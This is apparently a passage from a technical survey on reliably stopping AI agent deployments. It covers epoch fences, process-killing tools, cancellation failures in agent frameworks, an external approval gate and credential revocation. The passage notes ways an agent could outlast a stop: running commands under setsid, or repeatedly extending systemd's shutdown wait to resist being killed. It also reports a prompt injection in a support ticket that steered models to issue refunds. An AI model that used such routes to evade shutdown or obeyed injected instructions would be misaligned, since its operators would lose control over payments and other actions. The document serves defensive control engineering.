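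- **Quiescent** means that every listed system has a fence, every handoff has a final outcome, and nothing can produce a new effect under the retired epoch.
- **Not quiescent** means that there is evidence of something still open, such as a queued task.
- **Indeterminate** means that nobody has found anything open but some of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

Evidence of open work outranks missing evidence, so one known queued task makes the verdict "not quiescent" even if other systems haven't replied.

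Suppose the operator of the accounts-payable deployment had ordered a root cut at 16:05, and every provider inside the company had installed its fence by 16:06. The subagents' access token would not expire until 16:15, but the payment service would reject it because it belongs to epoch 7. The nightly job could start a new orchestrator at 02:00, but the orchestrator would have no authority to pay anyone unless the scheduler's authority came from a separate root. In that case, the operator would have to cut that root too.

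What happens to the queued payment depends on where the company puts the fence. If the payment worker checks the epoch immediately before it contacts the bank, the verdict at 16:10 is "not quiescent", because the payment has no final outcome. The fence then rejects the payment at 16:20. This works only if the payment carries the epoch under which the subagent submitted it, since the payment worker would otherwise send it under its own credential.

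If the payment service's check at 16:03 is the only one, the protocol treats the payment as already committed. The verdict could then be "quiescent", with a proper receipt for the payment, even though $18,400 would still leave the account at 16:20. An operator therefore needs to read the receipts as well as the verdict.

That leaves the supplier's agent, which accepted the request to release the shipment at 16:04. If the supplier confirms that the release is complete and that nothing else will follow, the verdict can be "quiescent", even though the shipment has gone. If the supplier provides no reliable evidence, the verdict after 16:20 is "indeterminate" and stays that way.

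### What Zhu and Wang tested

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and ran it on 17 cases, and every outcome matched the one they had specified in advance. The most useful cases compare a cancellation, a cut and a fence. In each one, a worker process scheduled an action and reported that it was ready. The test program sent a cancellation, and the worker acknowledged it but then attempted the action anyway.

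| Controls in place | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and root cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, root cut and fence | 2 | Rejected in both |

The action and the order of events were the same in all five runs, so it is reasonable to attribute the rejections to the fence. The fence also worked in a run where the ledger restarted and another where a process had loaded its data before the cut.

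Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate checker that examines the record of each run without using the protocol's own code. Its results matched all 17 outcomes. They then altered the records in 44 ways, for instance by moving a handoff to after the cut, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that they would not expose the changes. The checker rejected all 44 altered records, so it was detecting impossible sequences of events and not just damaged files.

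These results show that the mechanism can work as designed, but they provide very little evidence about how often it would fail in a real deployment. Zhu and Wang chose the cases, the expected outcomes and the alterations, so any kind of failure they didn't think of would be missing from all three. The "actions" were also inert entries in a local file, and the tests contacted no real payment service, agent protocol or cloud provider.

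The hardest requirement to meet in practice is probably a complete list of systems and handoffs, which a small test program has by construction. Zhu and Wang's proof provides the broader guarantee, and Fokkink and colleagues' experience suggests that it would be worth testing with model checking.

### Services that nobody can certify

Zhu and Wang prove that some outside services can never receive a positive verdict. A supplier's system may have nothing left to do, or it may hold a delayed task that will take effect tomorrow under the old authority. If the supplier answers no reliable queries, enforces no fence or expiry time, and issues no final receipts, the operator has the same evidence in both cases.

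The evidence is the same in both situations, so a rule that certifies the supplier as stopped in the first will wrongly certify it in the second. A rule that never certifies the supplier avoids this error, but it also withholds certification in the first situation, where the supplier has stopped. Better analysis of the same evidence can't solve this, and neither can waiting, since the task may be due after any deadline the operator chooses.

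However, an operator can sometimes certify a service that doesn't answer questions. If the request to the supplier's agent had carried an expiry time, and the supplier reliably enforced it for any work that followed from the request, the operator could certify that part of the deployment once the time had passed. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the service uses a trusted clock with a known maximum error. The operator has to arrange the expiry before sending the request, because by 16:05 the supplier's agent has already accepted it.

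## How operating systems and supervisors stop a process and its descendants

An operator has to build a protocol like Zhu and Wang's into a deployment before anything goes wrong. For programs on the operator's own machines, simpler tools come with the operating system and with supervisors, which are programs that start, watch and stop other programs. The tools' behavior is documented by their developers, and anyone with a Linux machine can check most of it in a few minutes. These tools can stop a process and all its descendants, but the most obvious command often doesn't do this, and some of the tools restart whatever the operator kills.

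### Orphans and process groups

On Linux and other Unix systems, a process's children keep running after it dies. Another process adopts them, usually process 1, the first one the system starts. A program can become a "subreaper" to adopt its own orphaned descendants. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2026), this lets a manager find out when one of them ends. But adoption doesn't stop them, so the three subagents in the accounts-payable example would still have outlived the orchestrator if they had run on its machine.

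To stop a process, an operator sends it a signal. SIGTERM is a request to stop that the program can ignore, so this is cooperative cancellation. SIGKILL is preemptive termination, because the program gets no chance to respond. An operator can also signal a whole process group, which children join automatically when they start, as happens when someone presses Ctrl-C in a terminal. But a process can leave its group with a single system call, and background services routinely do. An agent that can run shell commands can run one outside its own group just by putting "setsid" in front of it.

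Linux can also send a process a signal when its parent dies, but *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)* in the Linux man-pages lists several gaps. The child has to request the signal itself, and its own children don't inherit the setting. Linux clears the setting when the child runs certain programs with special privileges. If the parent has already died when the child makes the request, and no subreaper has adopted the child, the signal never comes. The test program *pdeath_signal.c* can reproduce this last case by making the child wait before requesting the signal.

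### Groups that children can't leave

A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes that the Linux kernel tracks together. A new process starts in its parent's cgroup, so a process's descendants stay in its group unless they are moved. According to the Linux kernel's *cgroup v2* documentation, moving a process requires writing its process ID to a file that belongs to the target group. An ordinary process without permission to write to that file can't leave its group, but an agent running with administrator rights might be able to.

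Even with a fixed group, a script that lists the processes and then kills them one at a time can miss a child started after the list was made. Brauner (2021) documented a kernel feature that solves this. Writing "1" to a file called cgroup.kill sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and in all the groups below it. According to the patch notes in the Linux kernel mailing list's *cgroup* thread, the kernel marks the group before the killing starts, and any child created while the mark is in place also gets a SIGKILL.

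A complete kill must reach every process in a set, and processes must be unable to leave that set. Killing a process group reaches every current member but misses any process that left earlier. A killed process stuck inside the kernel, for example waiting for a failed network drive, may take a while to die, but it can't run any more of its own code in the meantime.

### Supervision trees in Erlang/OTP

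Erlang is a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, and OTP is its standard set of libraries. An Erlang program consists of many small processes inside one runtime system, and developers usually arrange them in a tree. Workers carry out the program's tasks, and supervisors start, monitor and stop the workers or supervisors below them.

The tree depends on links between processes. When a process ends, the runtime sends an exit signal to every process linked to it, and according to Erlang/OTP's *Processes*, the receiver can't prevent the signal from arriving. By default, the linked processes end too if the exit was abnormal. A parent that crashes therefore ends its children, unlike in Unix, but a parent that finishes normally leaves them running.

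An Erlang process can also "trap" exits, which turns exit signals into ordinary messages. Supervisors do this so that they can respond when a child dies. The one exception, according to Erlang/OTP's *Erlang Reference Manual*, is an exit signal with the reason "kill", which ends the process even if it traps exits.

A supervisor's main job is to keep its children running, and the developer chooses what it restarts:

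- **one_for_one**, the default, restarts only the child that died.
- **one_for_all** stops all the other children and restarts the whole set.
- **rest_for_one** stops and restarts the dead child and those that started after it, which suits children that depend on earlier ones.

Each child also has a restart type, which is permanent by default. A permanent child always restarts, a transient one restarts only after an abnormal exit, and a temporary one never restarts.

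An Erlang/OTP supervisor shuts down by stopping its children in the reverse of their start order. It sends each child an exit signal with the reason "shutdown", waits, and sends "kill" if the child hasn't ended in time. *Supervisor behaviour*, the version 29 reference page, gives a default wait of five seconds for a worker and no limit for a child supervisor, which needs time to stop its own children.

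Suppose the accounts-payable deployment ran as a three-level Erlang tree. The top supervisor starts a credential client, then a payment supervisor with the payment worker below it, then a subagent supervisor that starts the reader, the matcher and the payer. The developer has given the payment worker 30 seconds to finish a transfer and left everything else at the default. If the operator stops the top supervisor at 16:05:00 and every worker ignores the request, the shutdown goes like this:

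| Process | Receives "shutdown" | Receives "kill" |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | 16:05:00 | 16:05:05 |
| Matcher | 16:05:05 | 16:05:10 |
| Reader | 16:05:10 | 16:05:15 |
| Payment worker | 16:05:15 | 16:05:45 |
| Credential client | 16:05:45 | 16:05:50 |

The worst case is 3 × 5 + 30 + 5 = 50 seconds, ignoring the brief time each kill takes. A supervisor's worst case is the sum of its children's worst cases. With 300 readers instead of one, the readers alone could take 25 minutes. Erlang's simple_one_for_one supervisor, which is meant for large numbers of identical children, stops them all in parallel, so it would need only about five seconds to stop 300 readers.

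Reverse order works well for an orderly exit because no process loses a service it still depends on, but it works less well in an emergency. The payment worker is the only process that can move money, and the shutdown may not reach it for 15 seconds, during which it can keep sending payments. An operator worried about payments should stop that worker first, or the developer can set its shutdown to "brutal_kill", which skips the wait.

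Shortening the workers' time limits is a safer way to cap the total shutdown time than giving the subagent supervisor a limit of, say, ten seconds. The Erlang documentation warns against limiting the supervisor because the supervisor may unlink a child to stop it, then be killed before the child has stopped, which leaves the child running with no link to anything. A worker with no limit can hold up the entire shutdown.

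Version 29 also added a command that stops a supervisor and waits for it to finish. If a process inside the tree calls this command, the process and the supervisor wait for each other to finish until a timeout breaks the deadlock. An orchestrator should therefore use something outside its own tree to shut the tree down.

Erlang supervision covers only Erlang processes. A shell command started by a worker is an ordinary Unix process and may keep running after the worker exits. A developer who runs agents this way also needs to run the whole Erlang system inside a control group.

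### Grace periods in systemd and Kubernetes

systemd starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, and it puts each service in its own control group. By default, systemd stops a service by sending SIGTERM to every process in the group and then SIGKILL to any that remain. The default wait between the two is 90 seconds in systemd version 261. The developer can instead choose to kill only the main process, or none, but the documentation advises against both because other processes can then keep running while systemd considers the service stopped.

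The wait can be longer than 90 seconds. If a service has its own stop command, systemd runs it first with a separate 90-second limit, so a command that hangs could delay SIGKILL until three minutes after the operator's request. A service of the "notify" type, which reports its status to systemd, can also extend the wait repeatedly, as long as each request arrives before the last extension runs out. This is useful for a database that is saving its data, but a poor choice for an agent that might resist shutdown, since the agent could delay the forced kill indefinitely.

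Kubernetes runs containers (packaged programs with their own files and settings) across many machines. It groups containers into pods, and a program called the kubelet manages the pods on each machine. When someone deletes a pod, the kubelet has SIGTERM sent to the main process in each container. By default, anything still running after 30 seconds is sent SIGKILL. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the full period begins again if the kubelet restarts during the wait, so a restart after 29 seconds would give a pod nearly a minute in total to shut down.

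| System | Default wait before a forced kill | Restarts after a crash by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Erlang/OTP worker | 5 seconds | Yes |
| Erlang/OTP supervisor | No limit | Yes |
| systemd service | 90 seconds | No |
| Kubernetes pod | 30 seconds | Yes |

Forced deletion in Kubernetes removes a pod's record immediately, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the pod has stopped. The documentation warns that the pod "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely", which could easily happen if its machine has lost contact with the control plane. An operator who forced the deletion to save time would then see no pod in the list while an agent was still running. Ordinary deletion leaves the pod marked "Terminating", which correctly shows that it may still be running.

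Kubernetes also records which object owns which. For example, a CronJob owns the jobs it starts on a schedule, and each job owns its pods. When someone deletes an owner, a garbage collector deletes everything below it. By default, Kubernetes removes the owner first and the rest in the background, so work may still be running after the owner is gone. In "foreground" mode, the owner can stay visible until its dependents are gone.

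There is also an "orphan" mode, which deletes the owner but leaves its dependents running. This is useful for replacing a controller without interrupting a live service, but wrong for an emergency stop. Cascading deletion also requires complete ownership records. If an agent with permission to create jobs creates one without naming an owner, that job remains after everything else is deleted.

### Structured concurrency

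Structured concurrency prevents orphans inside a single program by ensuring that no task outlives the block of code that started it. Python has supported this since version 3.11 through task groups. The program opens a group, starts tasks in it, and can't move past the end of the block until all of them have finished. If one task fails, the group cancels the others and waits for them to end. So if a function starts all its tasks through groups, none of them are still running when it returns.

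The rule guarantees that a parent waits for its children, but not that the children stop. Cancellation in Python is cooperative. The task receives an exception (an error that interrupts normal execution) the next time it pauses, and it can catch the exception and carry on. A task that does this, or that never pauses, keeps its parent waiting. A program that hangs is probably better than one that leaves an orphaned task running unnoticed, because someone will notice the hang and can kill the whole process. How well agent frameworks handle cancellation in practice needs to be tested.

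### Why killed processes come back

A supervisor keeps a record of which processes should be running and restarts any that are missing. If an operator kills a process without using the supervisor's own stop command, the supervisor can't distinguish that from a crash. To stop the process for good, the operator has to change the record.

Suppose systemd runs the orchestrator with the restart setting "on-failure", which its documentation recommends for long-running services. If the operator sends SIGKILL directly to the orchestrator, systemd treats this as a failure and restarts it 100 milliseconds later. If the operator sends SIGTERM and the orchestrator exits, systemd counts this as a clean exit and doesn't restart it. Under the setting "always", systemd restarts it in both cases. The operator should use "systemctl stop", after which systemd doesn't restart the service. A timer can still start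 it at the next scheduled time, so the operator also needs to stop the timer or "mask" the service, which blocks every way of starting it.

In Kubernetes, when an operator deletes a pod that belongs to a larger deployment, the controller creates another one. The controller stops counting the old pod as soon as it begins to shut down, so two copies of a faulty agent may run at once for up to 30 seconds. The operator can avoid this by setting the desired number of pods to zero. For a nightly job, the operator can suspend the CronJob, which prevents new runs but doesn't affect any that have already started.

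Restart limits don't solve the problem, because they are meant to break crash loops. An Erlang supervisor by default allows one restart in five seconds. If an operator kills the same worker twice in that time, the supervisor stops all its other children and then itself, and the supervisor above may start the whole group again. An operator who kills the worker once a minute never reaches the limit. The limits also multiply across levels of supervisors. In an example from Erlang/OTP's design guide, *Supervisor Behaviour*, two levels that each allow ten restarts will restart a failing process 100 times before the program stops.

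An operator may also have to change more than one record. In Erlang, an operator can stop a child and delete its entry from the supervisor's list, but if the supervisor restarts, it reads the original list from its code and starts the child again. Many companies run tools that reapply a saved configuration to Kubernetes every few minutes, which would restore the pods after an operator had set their number to zero. The operator has to change the highest-level record that still specifies the process, and should do so before killing anything.

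### The limit of the operator's own machines

Signals and control groups work within one operating system, and Kubernetes works within the machines that have joined its cluster. Erlang links can connect processes on different machines, but only if both machines run Erlang and are set up to connect to each other. None of these tools reaches the supplier's agent. Killing every local process may close the network connection between the two companies, but the supplier's agent can still release the shipment without it.

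## Controlled tests of cancellation in agent frameworks

Killing a process ends every run inside it, so an operator who wants to stop just one run usually depends on the agent framework, the library developers use to build a harness. Most frameworks offer an approval gate, which pauses a run until a person decides, and a way to cancel a run or limit its time. In July 2026, Khan tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. In all six, at least one action took effect after a control had supposedly stopped it.

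### Asking code to stop and forcing it to stop

Under cooperative cancellation, whoever wants to stop a task sets a marker, called a cancel flag or token, and the task checks it at points its developer chose. A payment subagent might check before each invoice. If the flag is set, the subagent can finish the current record, close its files and exit.

The subagent can check the flag only while its own code is running. Suppose it calls the bank and the call blocks, so the thread (one line of execution within a program) does nothing until the bank answers. If the answer takes 30 seconds, the thread can't check the flag for 30 seconds, and by then the bank has the payment.

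Asynchronous code hands control back to the framework while it waits, so the framework can cancel it then. But many tools use blocking code, which frameworks run on separate threads. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) program for testing models, has a command that cancels a single tool call. According to AISI's *Control Channel*, a call that is waiting asynchronously stops immediately, but blocking code in a thread may never respond to the command. The operator then has to cancel the whole test item and, if that fails too, kill the process.

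Killing a thread is unsafe because it may be partway through changing memory that it shares with other threads. Threads use locks to keep others from using data while they change it. Suppose a thread is moving $400 between two ledger entries and is killed after subtracting the money from the first but before adding it to the second. If its lock is never released, every thread that needs the ledger waits forever, and if the lock is released, the other threads read a ledger that is missing $400.

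Java's Thread.stop command forced a thread to stop and released its locks, even if the data they protected was only partly updated. Java's developers advised against using it from 1998 and disabled it in 2023. Its replacement is a request to stop, which the thread can ignore. Forcibly ending a whole process is safer because its locks and in-memory data disappear together, although a half-written file can remain on disk.

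### Four ways an action can outlive a stop

Khan wrote a small test program for each control, with no language model involved. An "action" was an entry in a log, which showed exactly when it took effect and how many times. Before running each test, Khan fixed what would count as a failure, based on four requirements:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect.
- An action that someone rejects never takes effect.
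- Pausing and resuming a run doesn't make any action take effect twice.
- After the caller learns that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more takes effect.

The frameworks don't formally guarantee any of this. Khan infers it from the names of the controls and their documentation. For instance, the documentation for LangGraph, one of the six, describes its gate as a way to "pause graph execution", which suggests the whole run pauses and not just one branch.

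This table gives a hypothetical example of each failure.

| Failure | Start | Stop or pause | What happens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling leak | 16:00:00: one step starts two branches, one asking for approval and one sending a payment | 16:00:00: the run pauses for approval | The payment goes out during the pause, and the operator's rejection at 16:02:00 is too late |
| Double execution on resume | 16:00:00: a step sends a payment, then asks for approval to close the invoice | 16:00:01: the run pauses for approval | 16:02:00: the operator approves, the step starts again from the top, and a second payment goes out |
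| Cancellation orphan | 16:00:00: a tool starts ten seconds of checks on a separate thread before paying | 16:00:03: the framework reports that it has cancelled the run | 16:00:10: the thread sends the payment |
| Timeout zombie | 16:00:00: the same tool starts with a five-second limit | 16:00:05: the framework reports a timeout | 16:00:10: the thread sends the payment |

### Results by framework

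| Framework | Sibling leak | Double execution | Cancellation orphan | Timeout zombie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such gate | No result | Yes | No, but the action still happens after the deadline |

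The sibling leak appeared in all five frameworks that have a gate. The gate pauses only its own branch. The framework finishes the other branch before it returns control to anyone who could reject the action, so a faster operator wouldn't prevent the leak.

Double execution happens in both versions of LangGraph because they resume a run by repeating the interrupted step from the beginning. LangGraph's documentation describes this behavior. The three frameworks without the problem save the work a step has already completed.

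Whether cancellation works depends on how the developer wrote the tool. LangGraph, the Microsoft framework and the OpenAI kit all cancelled asynchronous Python tools cleanly, but the same tools ran to completion when placed on a thread. In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools kept going, because the language has no way to interrupt them from outside. An operator who presses "cancel" can't see how the tool was written or whether it is still running.

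The frameworks differ most on timeouts. The OpenAI kit doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't cancel, which seems the best approach, since the developer learns about the problem before deployment. CrewAI makes the caller wait until the overdue work has finished and taken effect, then reports a timeout. LangGraph's Python version and the Microsoft framework have no run timeout of their own, so Khan tested them with the host language's timeout.

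These results are fairly convincing evidence that the failures exist. The programs are small and contain no randomness, others can run the code, and the results were the same in at least three computing environments. But Khan is an independent researcher working alone, the paper is a preprint, and a new release of any framework could change its row in the table.

### Where the leak begins and ends

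To check that the sibling leak wasn't limited to hand-written examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each had three to eight parts, including one approval gate and one to three actions.

| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
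| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

The pause takes effect at the end of the current step. A LangGraph developer can therefore prevent the leak by never putting a consequential action in the same step as an approval gate, though this makes the system somewhat slower.

As the last row shows, the gate always held the action behind it, so a payment that needed its own approval would have waited. The leak affects other actions in the same step. An operator can therefore rely on the gate to check one payment, but not to freeze a run while they investigate.

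### A comparison with Temporal

Developers often make workflows more reliable with a durable-execution engine, which records every completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on one such engine, Temporal, which fixed only one of the four failures. When Khan forced a workflow to replay its whole history, Temporal reused the recorded result of an action that had already taken effect instead of repeating the action.

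A payment in a parallel branch would still go out while the workflow waited for approval. Tools also carried out actions after a timeout. Cancellation worked only for tools that send regular heartbeats to Temporal, because the cancellation reaches the tool through the same channel. A blocking tool without heartbeats finished its work after the caller had seen the cancellation.

Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative and doesn't imply that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so a developer who reads it carefully would expect these results. Still, the results suggest that better record-keeping alone won't produce a reliable stop.

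### How often models trigger the leak

The sibling leak occurs only when a model requests several tool calls at once, so Khan measured how often models do this. Khan used ten tasks written for the purpose and counted the runs in which a model requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup. Khan then took three tasks likely to produce this combination and ran the models' requests through LangGraph.

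| Model | Combined calls in the ten tasks | Leaks in the three selected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (two versions) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

In total, 215 of 1,200 live runs leaked. Every run in which a model combined the calls leaked, largely because the test workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. In a deployment that required approval for the action itself, the action would have waited, and only the harmless lookup would have run during the pause. I therefore read the 215 as a count of how often models combine calls in tasks chosen to encourage it, not as an estimate of how often real payments escape approval.

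The way a model is served also changes the result. Llama almost never combined calls through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, but it did so in 8% of classifiable runs through a different provider. Caution doesn't explain the low rate, because Llama still made one call at a time through OpenRouter when Khan removed the consequential tool and left only harmless ones.

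Khan also tried τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that other researchers wrote. Over 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. No model paired a change with a lookup in any of the 71 batches that contained a change. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in nine of its 52 batches that contained a change, while Claude never did. Requesting changes together is more dangerous than pairing a change with a lookup, because holding one change for approval doesn't hold the others.

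Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend more on the task than on the model's general habits. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Attackers can also encourage this behavior. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o combined the refund with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none.

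These tests don't show how often such failures occur in real deployments, and Khan doesn't claim they do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. Khan also found 13 reports of similar failures in public bug trackers: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated work on resume and two about cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex user's task ran to completion after its run had timed out or the user had cancelled it. But no report described an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve another.

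LangGraph's maintainers had already opened an issue about handling several approvals at once. They had merged a partial fix, and in January 2026 they closed three related bugs, but the general issue was still open in July. Other developers have reproduced a separate LangGraph bug that Khan reported, in which a crash at the wrong moment makes a completed step run again.

### An external gate for every action

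Khan argues that when a gate and an action share a step, one of three things must happen: the action waits for the gate and the framework loses some parallelism, the action leaks, or something outside the step's schedule decides whether the action may proceed. Khan took the third approach and built SoundGate, a program that every tool must ask for permission immediately before acting.

Each request includes the run's identifier, a key for the particular action, such as "pay invoice 2207", and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate makes these checks in order:

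1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action for this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until someone decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the tool carries it out.

An orphaned thread can keep calculating after a cancellation. SoundGate rejects its payment request, but only if the thread sends the request after its ten seconds of checks.

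A tool that makes up a new key on each attempt defeats the check for duplicates, so a resumed run could pay twice. If two different payments share a key, SoundGate refuses the second one. An invoice number works well as the key if the company pays each invoice only once.

SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and no action leaked when Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with it. It also released the actions it should have. Khan checked its core rules with model checking and other formal methods, and found a bug that could make SoundGate record an action as rejected after releasing it.

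All of this depends on complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool to SoundGate, that tool can act without permission. To prevent this, Khan has the operating system block a tool's network connections to everything except SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of quietly sending a payment. Separate restrictions cover files and shared memory. A real deployment would presumably also need a trusted component outside these restrictions to carry out approved actions. Khan's framework tests under these restrictions didn't need one because they used no outside services.

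The delay SoundGate adds is short compared with most of the actions that need a gate. A request took a median of 53 microseconds on one machine when SoundGate kept its records only in memory. Saving each decision to disk, which lets the records survive a crash, raised this to roughly 7–11 milliseconds. With disk saving on, SoundGate could handle about 12,000 requests a second from 128 clients. In 20 τ-bench conversations of around half a minute each, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each change.

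The code that connects a Python tool to SoundGate is 22 lines long, but finding every tool in a large codebase that can affect the outside world would take much more work. SoundGate also fails closed, so an outage stops every gated action. When Khan killed the leading copy in a three-copy version, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused an action that the first had already released. With an artificial network delay of 10 milliseconds per round trip, the median request took about 21 milliseconds.

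### Cancelling a task on someone else's system

SoundGate can hold a request before it leaves the company, but stopping work on a remote system depends on the protocol and on whoever runs that system. Neither A2A nor MCP guarantees that a cancellation will succeed.

In MCP, how a client cancels a request depends on how it connects to the server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client that uses a web connection cancels a request by closing the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. Killing the client closes the connection, so the server must then cancel the request. A client that communicates with a local program through standard input and output has to send a cancellation message, which it can't do once an operator has killed it.

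The server should then stop the work, but it may ignore a cancellation message if the work can't be cancelled. It should not respond to a cancelled request, so the client doesn't find out whether the work stopped in time.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension with different rules for long-running work. The server answers the original request with a task identifier, which the client uses to check progress or ask for cancellation. That answer completes the request, so closing the connection afterwards no longer cancels the work.

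The server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The task's status can stay at "working" after the acknowledgement and later change to "completed". The client may delete its records as soon as it requests cancellation, which is convenient for a program but a bad idea during a shutdown, when the operator needs to know how the task ended. Each task can also have a time limit, after which the server may discard the task's record. Unlike the expiry of a lease, this doesn't require the work to stop.

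The July 2026 revision also removed the command that listed a client's tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP. The extension recommends that clients save task identifiers to durable storage so they can resume checking after a crash. An operator also needs the identifiers for shutdown. If the accounts-payable orchestrator had used an MCP task to ask the supplier to release the shipment, and had kept the identifier only in memory, killing the orchestrator at 16:05 would have destroyed the identifier. The operator would then have had to phone the supplier to ask for a cancellation.

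## Measurements of how long revoked credentials keep working

An operator who can't reach an agent's process can still stop most of what the agent does by taking away its access. To pay a supplier or update a database, an agent sends a request to a service, which checks the agent's credential before acting. Once the service rejects the credential, the agent may keep running, but its requests fail. The operator only has to reach the service or the issuer, the system that hands out credentials.

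The catch is that a revoked credential keeps working until the service finds out. Depending on the design, this can take seconds or months.

### Two ways to check a token

Many services use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account. OAuth includes a request for the issuer to cancel a token. But *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that the standard allows for some servers learning of a cancellation later than others.

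Some tokens are random strings that carry no information, so the service has to check with the issuer whether each one is still valid. This check is called introspection in OAuth, and the service may save and reuse the result for a short time. Other tokens, called self-contained, carry a list of permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature, which the service can verify without contacting the issuer. If the issuer cancels a self-contained token, the service therefore keeps accepting it until it expires, unless something else notifies the service.

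Let P be the time a revocation takes to reach every copy of the issuer, C the time for which a service reuses a saved answer, and R the token's remaining lifetime. The longest a token can keep working after revocation is

- P + C if the service asks the issuer, or R if that is shorter
- R if the token is self-contained, which is the full lifetime if the operator revokes it just after issue.

In the accounts-payable example, the orchestrator fetched a 15-minute token at 16:00. Suppose the operator revokes it at exactly 16:05 and the issuer's copies take five seconds to sync.

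| How the payment service checks | Token stops working by | Worst case for any revocation time |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer every time | 16:05:05 | 5 seconds |
| Asks the issuer, saves answers for 60 seconds | 16:06:05 | 65 seconds |
| Verifies a self-contained token every time | 16:15:00 | 15 minutes |
| Verifies a self-contained token, saves the result for 60 seconds | 16:16:00 | 16 minutes |

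The last row describes a mistake that is easy to make. If the service verifies the token at 16:14:59 and saves the result for a full minute, it will keep accepting the token after it expires. The saved result should expire when the token does.

If the payer submits a payment every 20 seconds, it can submit about 30 more after revocation with a self-contained token, up to four with the 60-second cache, and at most one without the cache.

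These figures also assume that nobody can renew the token. OAuth issuers often provide a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. If the operator cancels only the access token, a program that is still running can keep using the refresh token to get new ones and so keep its access indefinitely.

### Three decades of web certificates

Websites have used revocable credentials since the 1990s, so they provide the longest record of revocation at scale. A certificate authority signs a certificate that ties a site's name to a cryptographic key, and browsers accept it until it expires. If someone steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but a browser detects the revocation only if it checks for it. It can check a published list of revoked certificates or query the authority about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status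 Protocol (OCSP).

Browsers often didn't check whether certificates had been revoked. Liu, Tome and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system for *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), and none of the mobile browsers ever checked. Their internet scans also found that certificate authorities had revoked about 8% of the certificates that websites were serving. Browsers have changed since then, so these numbers are out of date.

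Answering the checks was also a lot of work. According to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025), Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at the peak in early 2025, more than 140,000 a second. Each request revealed to Let's Encrypt which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt shut the service down on 6 August 2025, mainly for privacy and partly to simplify its systems, and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates.

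The industry had already begun to rely less on revocation. In August 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to make OCSP optional, require certificate revocation lists and allow short-lived certificates. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* describes this as sidestepping a long struggle with revocation checking.

In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, available to everyone. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* calls revocation "an unreliable system" that can leave users exposed for up to 90 days, the lifetime of Let's Encrypt's standard certificates. The short certificates cut that maximum by a factor of 13.5. They are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, but it is reducing its standard lifetime to 45 days over the next few years.

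This history only partly applies to agents that use a company's internal services. Certificate authorities had to serve billions of browsers that other organisations wrote, but a company can make its own payment service check every request with the issuer. Privacy, the main reason for ending OCSP, is also hardly a concern for these internal checks. The history is more relevant to tokens that agents use with outside companies, because the operator can't make those companies check whether a token has been revoked.

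### Notifying services of a revocation

An issuer can also notify services when it revokes access, so that they don't have to check with it on every request. Microsoft calls its version continuous access evaluation. According to its documentation, a service may take up to 15 minutes to respond to an event such as an administrator disabling an account. Because services receive these notices, tokens can last up to 28 hours instead of the usual hour or so.

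In the worst case, a 15-minute delay is no better than letting the accounts-payable token expire. If the notification never arrives, a service could keep accepting a 28-hour token for more than a day.

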